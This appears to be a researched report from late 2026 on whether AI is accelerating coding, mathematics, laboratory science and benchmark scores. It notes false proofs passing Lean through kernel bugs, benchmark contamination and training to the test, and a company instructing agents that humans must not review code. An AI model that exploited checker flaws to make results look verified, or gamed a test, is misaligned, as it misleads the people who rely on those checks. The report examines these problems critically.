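Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. If none of that code would have been written without AI, output would have risen by 41%. They estimate that it actually rose by 3.6%, according to the paper's public dataset, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026). These estimates show that AI can write a large share of code without having much effect on total output, though they largely predate the agents of 2026, which may add more.

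### The port of Bun

AI agents have produced much more dramatic results on some large projects. In 2026, agents ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, to another programming language, producing 535,496 lines of code in 11 days.

A port suits agents unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and nobody has to decide which features users need. Bun also had an extensive set of tests, so most of the work that slows down an ordinary project was already done. The agents could use the tests to find where the new version behaved differently, and keep correcting it without waiting for a person to judge each change.

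The Bun port is good evidence that agents can quickly complete a huge amount of well-specified programming. It is much weaker evidence of how fast they could design a new product. Users also gained less than the number of lines would suggest, because a successful port mostly reproduces a program they already had.

### Whether the bottlenecks are easing

Review was the clearest bottleneck at the company with the doubling target. Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

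Developers disagree about whether to drop human review of code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the obstacle to faster development and another that wants people involved at every step. The company StrongDM, for example, tells its agents that people must not review code. Companies can keep review from limiting output by doing without it, but this may cause problems later. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers had to undo, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. They could not measure outages, hidden defects or how hard the code will be to maintain.

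Fitting new code into an existing system remains difficult. At the same company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. In the Alibaba-led test, GPT-6 Astra completed 41% of local edits but 17.9% of changes across a whole project. OpenAI's agents also do worst at writing code for its existing systems. Newer models are improving at this work, but most companies have old code that they can't easily replace.

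The field studies are too early to show what the latest models have changed. The records in the study by He and colleagues end in April 2026, and Demirer and colleagues published in May, before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out. If those models can take over more of the review and integration, releases should start to catch up with commits. Limited demand could still reduce the benefits, since better coding agents do not give people more time to try new apps.

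## Whether AI is making scientific discoveries faster

AI systems helped settle two of the most famous open problems in mathematics in late 2026. OpenAI published a proof about the equations of fluid flow in September. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Computers have checked both proofs. The laboratory sciences have no comparable result, and there is much less evidence that AI is speeding them up.

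Scientists have to choose which questions are worth the effort, find answers, and confirm that the answers hold in the real world. AI has improved fastest at finding answers in mathematics, where confirming them doesn't require experiments.

### From known answers to open problems

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems, but the people who wrote them already know the answers. The best model scored about 5% on the original 50 problems in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

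The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version of Tier 4, with 43 problems, in June 2026. The corrections can explain little of this rise, even though wrong answer keys lower a good model's score. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% overall would still have solved less than 9% of the rest.

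Epoch also tests models on 68 of the many open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. With a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them, or 3%. Unlike Tier 4 problems, which have known answers, open problems may need methods that don't exist yet. The Erdős test is useful because it counts failures. Announcements of famous results seldom mention failures, so they can't show how often a model solves the open problems it is given.

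### What a Lean check guarantees

Many of the new proofs are too long to check by hand, so mathematicians rely on Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, a large program translates a proof written by a person or a model into elementary steps, and a small one, the *kernel*, checks that each step is valid. Most proofs also draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

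If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. According to Lean's reference manual, this protects against problems including unfinished proofs and accidental bugs in the tools that build proofs. A reader still has to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. Someone who forgets this could write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove.

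On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". They are whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* relays the developers' account of a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it in July 2026. Lean's proof-checking kernel accepted it because of a bug, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another flaw, since repaired, that made a nonsensical proof look checked. To guard against such bugs, programmers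 have written versions of the kernel in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another.

AI has made the formal checking of proofs far faster. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. After four years, a panel of twelve referees would say only that they were 99% sure of it. Hales began a computer check in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014. Buzzard had a five-year project to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, recalls that Buzzard laughed in April when someone asked whether AI would help. Claude produced a version in 11 days that ran to about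 13 million lines. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* notes that the mathematics is still Andrew Wiles's argument of 1995.

Libraries of checked proofs are growing quickly too. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the startup Axiom Math used agents to convert the Stacks Project, a reference work of roughly 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related fields, into about 16 million lines of checked code. Later proofs in those fields can build on the converted theorems.

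### A breakdown in the equations of fluid flow

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density, with velocity *u*, pressure *p* (divided by the density), viscosity *ν* and an outside force *f*, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side adds up the effects of pressure, internal friction and the outside force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

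OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove that a fluid's motion can break down. In the proof, a smooth force sets a fluid at rest in motion, and a vortex forms that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. This would prove statement C of the official problem, which allows an outside force, and OpenAI says the proof also covers D, a variant of C. A proof of C counts as a solution, but it leaves open statements A and B, which say that a fluid with no outside force never breaks down. OpenAI's example can't settle those because its fluid would stay at rest without the force. Superinteressante reports that mathematicians are debating whether the proof answers the original question.

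OpenAI's staff chose the problem and gave different versions of it to different groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity (the Euler equations), the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group, which ran roughly 10,000 agents at once, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

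The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. Those tokens would cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's list price of $50 per million, although OpenAI used an unreleased model that it calls significantly more capable. OpenAI also tried every other open Millennium problem and announced no solution to any of them.

Mathematicians were already close to this result. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Fields medallist Martin Hairer said everyone had expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had found a breakdown in the Euler equations with an outside force, building on several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that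 rumours about the pair's work prompted OpenAI's effort. AI may therefore have brought this result forward by a few years or less.

OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. The company thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. Axios asks in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. If they stop, AI will help them less.

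De Moura says the proof passed when members of the Lean community ran it through checkers they had built themselves. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR also believe it is correct. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s* where the sum itself has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. The positions of the zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for instance, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for counting them is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

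As recently as August, AI seemed a long way from proving the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude had failed to prove it, but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. The model also tried 650 ideas that didn't work. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the hypothesis itself. Even raising the minimum to 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because a vanishingly small share of the zeros could still have been exceptions.

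On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof that took a different approach. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the work took six weeks. He started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

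Alpöge was a very unusual user. He has a Princeton doctorate and had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. His own account suggests that the proof needed both his idea and Claude's ability to carry it through, so the proof is weak evidence of what Claude could do without him.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof and answered all four of Buzzard's questions:

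- The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code matched Mathlib's statement exactly.
- Several checkers accepted the proof, including two whose developers have proved, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

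The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. Andrew Sutherland, who ran separate checks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said the chance that something was wrong was about zero. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta, but according to iXBT it does not cover wider classes.

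The Clay Institute will consider a prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication and won general acceptance, and at least two years have passed, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

Understanding the proof is also taking longer than checking it. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper, saying a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, a number he later called a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the true length as 60,000 pages. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of the code with about 76,000 lines. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all the code under human direction, and that no mathematician had yet read the whole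 proof.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the short version by computer a day later. He is also writing an explanation for mathematicians, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The explanation had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but several intermediate results still lacked a readable proof (*Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

### The Jacobian conjecture and hundreds of smaller results

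Alpöge had already used Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much the map stretches area or volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. For example, the map from (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map from (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*) undoes it.

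A single counterexample refutes the conjecture, and mathematicians can check an explicit one with routine algebra instead of having to trust a long proof. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have verified the result. Akhil Mathew, of the University of Chicago, had suggested the problem to Alpöge.

OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger and is harder to assess. It contained 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof (Mehta counts 719). Some claimed to solve open problems, and others reported partial progress, including on the Riemann hypothesis. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors, so the total is not a count of confirmed discoveries. In late November thezvi listed another claim, that Anthropic had proved VP different from VNP.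 The VP versus VNP problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. The result would not settle P versus NP.

### Whether mathematics as a whole is moving faster

AI is clearly helping mathematicians solve some open problems sooner, but it is less clear that the rate will stay this high. Suppose a new model can solve 1,000 existing problems that earlier models couldn't, and a company uses it to solve them all in a month. The count of new theorems would jump and then fall back, unless the next model could solve problems this one couldn't or people posed new problems just as fast. We can't tell from a few months of results whether the pace has changed for good or a backlog is being cleared. The number of results also depends on how much a company spends. Astra solved 3% of the Erdős problems on a fixed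 budget, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the 722 manuscripts cost.

The jump from August to November on the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence of faster progress, because the problem stayed the same. But the human help changed from what Anthropic describes as mostly encouragement to a new approach supplied by a specialist. Another mathematician says he had worked on his own proof for over a decade and rushed it out after Alpöge's announcement. If his proof is correct, AI brought the result forward by much less time than the 167 years of failed attempts would suggest.

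Faster proofs also don't necessarily give mathematicians new ideas. Maynard told NPR that people had found it very difficult to learn anything from OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting. The Riemann proof has some immediate value even if nobody understands it, because mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the generalised hypothesis, and those covered by the new proof no longer depend on that assumption. But Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, expects a proof that people also understand to bring the larger benefit, a fuller dictionary for translating between branches of mathematics.

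People still chose nearly all of these problems. The Clay Institute had listed two of them for 26 years, and a colleague suggested the Jacobian conjecture. There is little evidence yet that AI can pick questions that open up a new field. thezvi mentions an OpenAI paper that may have developed new theory instead of solving an existing problem, but critics dispute this because they think it failed to cite relevant earlier work.

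### Evidence from the laboratory

On 23 September Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Claude may have noticed something the group had missed, but if its contribution depended on the group's four years of experiments, the episode shows little about how quickly AI could make such a discovery without that earlier work.

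A randomised trial gives more reliable evidence on a narrower question. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The main outcome was whether participants completed a whole sequence of laboratory tasks. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant.

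With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others (*p* = 0.059). Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so its result may not carry over to today's models or to experienced scientists.

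Automated laboratories reduce the need for skilled manual work. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, the robots tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After more than 36,000 reactions, the system had cut the cost of making one test protein by 40% compared with the previous best method. This is a real-world improvement, but OpenAI was reporting on its own product. The task also suited automation, since the robots could run thousands of small reactions in parallel and measure each result directly.

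Confirming a discovery can be harder than making the sample. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Leeman and colleagues found errors in how the laboratory's software had identified the products, and thought many of the samples were probably known compounds.

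The most demanding test of a drug is a trial in patients. Rentosertib, a treatment for a scarring disease of the lungs, is one of the drugs furthest along in development for which AI helped find both the biological target and the molecule. In a trial by Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial mainly tested safety and had only 71 patients in four groups, so larger trials will have to confirm the benefit.

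### Why experiments and trials take longer

The agents working on Navier–Stokes could test an idea as soon as they had written it down, and thousands of them could do so at once. But a biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and the result may vary between attempts. More computing power does little to shorten that wait, and it can't remove the need to repeat experiments, since halving the random error in an average takes four times as many measurements.

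Clinical trials are slower still. As in AI research, the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the total gain. If a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, and trials and approval take 8 of them, even instant laboratory work would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. Companies could run more trials at once, but each needs patients, doctors and money, and a trial of whether a drug prolongs life has to follow patients long enough to compare how long they survive.

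AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test, because most candidates fail. If 1 in 10 drugs that enter trials reaches patients, raising the rate to 1 in 5 would yield twice as many new treatments from the same number of candidates. The early evidence is mixed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, above the usual industry rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded, close to the usual rate.

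## Whether rising test scores show general ability

The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, rose from 0.5% to 62.7% between March and September 2026. AI models may have become much better at learning unfamiliar things, or developers may have trained them for this kind of puzzle. The difference matters for every benchmark in the debate about pace. Rising scores help predict how models will do at work nobody has tested if they reflect general ability, but if they come from targeted training, they mostly show where AI companies have spent their effort.

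### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet, an AI researcher, created ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none requires language or specialist knowledge (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

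ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used more complicated rules, often with several steps. People need about five minutes to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for the first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, a nonprofit that now runs the series.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the still puzzles with games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover the goal as well as the rules. For each level a model completes, it scores roughly

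(*h*/*a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions it took and *h* is the median number among people who completed that level. Taking twice as many actions as a person therefore earns 25%, and later levels count for more than early ones.

| Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3% (o3) | |
| Late 2025 | 31% (Gemini 3 Pro) | |
| March 2026 | | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
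| July 2026 | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| September 2026 | about 95% | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| November 2026 | | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Most of the rise probably came from solving more levels, not from using fewer actions. The score squares the ratio of human actions to the model's, which could make a small gain in efficiency look large. A model that went from three times the human number of actions to 1.2 times would rise from 11% to 69%. But *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, reports that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally needs about as many actions as a person.

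### How people do

The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 often point out that people can solve 100% of it, meaning that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished another.

OpenAI used the same records to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The private games, which the organisers use to rank models, are harder for people too. So GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% is probably better than an average person would score, although a "human score" of 100% makes it look much worse. OpenAI benefits from a low human average, but the completion counts suggest that its estimate is roughly right.

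Earlier versions of ARC-AGI show a similar gap between what some people can solve and what the average person solves. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two people, but the average score was about 60%. On the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, two testers scored 97% and 98%. In H-ARC, a larger study that *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites as a reliable human baseline, people solved about 64% of the public evaluation puzzles on average.

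### The same model with a better memory

The organisers published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same private games on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference was the harness. The effort settings also differed, but with both at "max" the scores were still 62.7% and 98.6%. The Standard harness, which produced the lower score, is the same for every company's models. It keeps a model's recent moves and any notes it wrote in its replies, but discards its private reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep that reasoning and to summarise older material when the record gets too long. The better run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

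OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise its history. Sol also wrote a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to work out the game again at every move.

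Astra's results at different effort levels also suggest that memory affects its scores. With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% at the "low" setting. A likely explanation is that a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its replies, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off.

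Neither harness contains advice about the games, so the ability to work out their rules comes from the model. Building on what it has learned over hundreds of moves depends on both the model and its memory. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies, while the 99.9% score is better for judging what Astra can do in a product that keeps its reasoning.

A harness can also hide a lack of general ability. Researchers at Duke University built one after seeing three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The gain came from a strategy that people had supplied, which helped only where it fit. The organisers therefore keep such harnesses out of their official ranking.

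Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake in its launch coverage. Differences in effort settings also distort comparisons. Claude Opus 5 was tested only at "high" effort, where Astra scored 54.8%. Comparing the two at that setting cuts Astra's lead from 33 points to 25, though the companies may define "high" differently.

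Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers warn Astra's record scores rely on heavily optimised prompts. This is a poor explanation for its 62.7% score on the games, because the organisers give every model the same prompt, a few sentences long. The organisers still don't consider Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals, which real life often lacks.

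### Training for the test

*Contamination* means that a benchmark's questions or answers have got into a model's training data. Chollet and Knoop's team found a sign of it when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzle files represent each colour by a number, and the test prompt didn't say which number stood for which colour, but the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. The team concluded that its training data contained a lot of ARC material, but they couldn't tell whether Google had included it on purpose or how much it helped.

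Keeping puzzles private prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on similar puzzles. The developer can have the model write new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times could cover most of the rules that a private set is likely to use.

A higher score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles doesn't have to mean more general ability, because specialised training can also raise scores. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, far too few for a useful chat assistant, and its creator trained it on the puzzles themselves. It scored 8%, while o3, a general model that could write code and essays, had scored 3%.

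ARC-AGI-3 has stronger protection. Of its 135 games, 110 are private, and the designers gave them different mechanics from the public ones. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models, and these could leak because they pass through the companies' servers. The organisers never rank models by their results on the public games, because a program that replays human moves can score 100% on them.

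Even so, Claude Opus 5's jump to 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July raised suspicions because Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it roughly tied with Fable 5, which it had beaten easily on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

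Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result could be an isolated weakness, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole. Together, the two results suggest that Opus 5 got better at unfamiliar games, but by much less than its ARC-AGI-3 score implied.

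Companies can also report scores selectively, by running a test with several prompts and settings and publishing the best result, or by leaving out benchmarks on which their model did badly. ARC Prize verifies scores itself because self-reported ones often come from different puzzles and prompts. Verification can't stop companies from choosing which benchmarks to advertise, and it can't fix a faulty test, as the audits of SWE-bench showed.

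### Why hard tests last less long

AI scores on hard tests now seem to rise much faster than they used to. The table shows how long the best score on each of four such tests took to pass 50%.

| Benchmark | Release | Later score | Time to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 53.5% in 2024 | about 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 54% in late 2025 | about 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 62.7% in September 2026 | under 6 months |
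| Humanity's Last Exam | early 2025 | 44.7% by April 2026 | over a year |

The model that scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 used a harness built for those puzzles, and it scored 31% without the harness. Developers also had some chance to prepare for ARC-AGI-3, because its organisers had released three games as a preview in July 2025.

Stronger incentives explain some of the change. The first ARC competition, in 2020, offered $20,000 in prizes, and this year's offers $2 million. By 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were all publishing ARC scores, so they had a reason to improve them. But a lack of effort only partly explains why ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for five years. Language models without step-by-step reasoning still did poorly on it in March 2026, which suggests that reasoning models brought a real new ability.

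A test can also have a short life because its questions are all about equally hard. If a model's chance of success follows the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and ability grows by *r* units a year, the time it takes to go from 10% to 90% is

2 ln 9 / (*αr*), or about 4.4 / (*αr*) years,

where *α* is the test's slope. With ability growing by 2 units a year, a test with a slope of 1 lasts 2.2 years and one with a slope of 3 lasts less than nine months. A run of short-lived tests can therefore mean that progress is faster or that the tests cover a narrower range of difficulty, and their lifetimes alone can't show which.

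Humanity's Last Exam covers a much wider range of subjects, from law to chemistry. Its organisers accepted only questions that the best models of the time got wrong. Lee reports that the top score rose from 13.4% at release to 44.7% by April 2026. That is about 1.7 logits in a little over a year, while the ARC-AGI-2 record rose by 5.7 logits in the fourteen months to July 2026. The slower rise fits the idea that broad expert knowledge is harder to train for than one kind of puzzle, though the two scales aren't strictly comparable. Errors in the exam's answer key may also hold scores down. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions.

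Whether a benchmark gives partial credit can change the apparent pace just as much. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Its tasks have many steps, so a score that counts only completed tasks can be much lower than one that gives credit for each part. Suppose a task has ten parts and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It scores 90% with partial credit but completes only about 35% of tasks. If its success rate on each part rises to 95%, the partial-credit score rises by 5 points and the completion rate by about 25.

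GPT-6 Astra's results on the Alibaba-led coding test showed a gap of this kind. Two OSWorld 2.0 scores are comparable only if both used the same scoring rule, since an apparent leap could otherwise come from a change in scoring.

### One common factor or many trained skills

If AI models have something like general ability, those that do well on one test should also do well on others. Statisticians describe this with a *common factor*. In its simplest form, model *i*'s score on test *j* is

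*x*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ,

where *g* is the model's general ability, *λ* is how strongly the test depends on it and *e* is everything else. If all the scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their *λ* values, so two tests with a *λ* of 0.9 have a correlation of 0.81.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for common factors behind models' benchmark scores and found one that dominated the results. A weaker second pattern separated models that were good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and mathematics. Burnham called this pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models fitted it best. A strong common factor would also produce the close link between Ho and colleagues' capability scores and METR's time horizons.

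But Burnham pointed out that the dominant factor may arise because skills carry over from one kind of task to another, or because developers are improving all of them at once. Two skills could have nothing in common except that companies train for both every year. If scores differ three times as much between generations of models as within a generation, the correlation between the two skills is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, across all models, but zero within a generation. A high correlation over several years is therefore weak evidence that training for one skill improves another.

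*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* takes the opposite view, that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are unrelated challenges, because models scored above 90% on many MMLU subjects but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. This doesn't follow either, since a student can use the same ability to get 90% on an easy exam and 20% on a hard one. The best ARC-AGI-2 scores have also since passed 90%.

Tests that developers have not targeted are more informative about general ability. On WeirdML, one such test, Epoch AI found no speed-up when reasoning models arrived. If one general ability had driven the speed-up on other measures, WeirdML scores should have risen faster too, although the series may be too short to show it. Like Opus 5's smaller gain on Witness, this suggests that general ability is growing more slowly than the headline benchmark scores imply.

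ARC-AGI-3 also tested how well skills carry over to new tasks. Google had reported a score of 77% on ARC-AGI-2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the model scored only 0.4% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Some of that drop reflects the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Nobody has published a score for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the private games with its reasoning kept between moves, so we don't know how much of the drop comes from the model's reasoning ability.

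## Progress on work that cannot be checked automatically

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that professionals had rated GPT-5.5's work as good as or better than a human expert's in about 85% of comparisons on GDPval, its test of office work. According to Newsroom America, METR reported in November that its staff had found no useful designs among the evaluations AI models wrote for them. Both results depend on human judgment, because no program can reliably tell a good legal memo or research plan from a bad one. Most of the measured speed-up since 2024 comes from code and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that it may not extend to work that people have to judge.

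### Why quick scoring makes training easier

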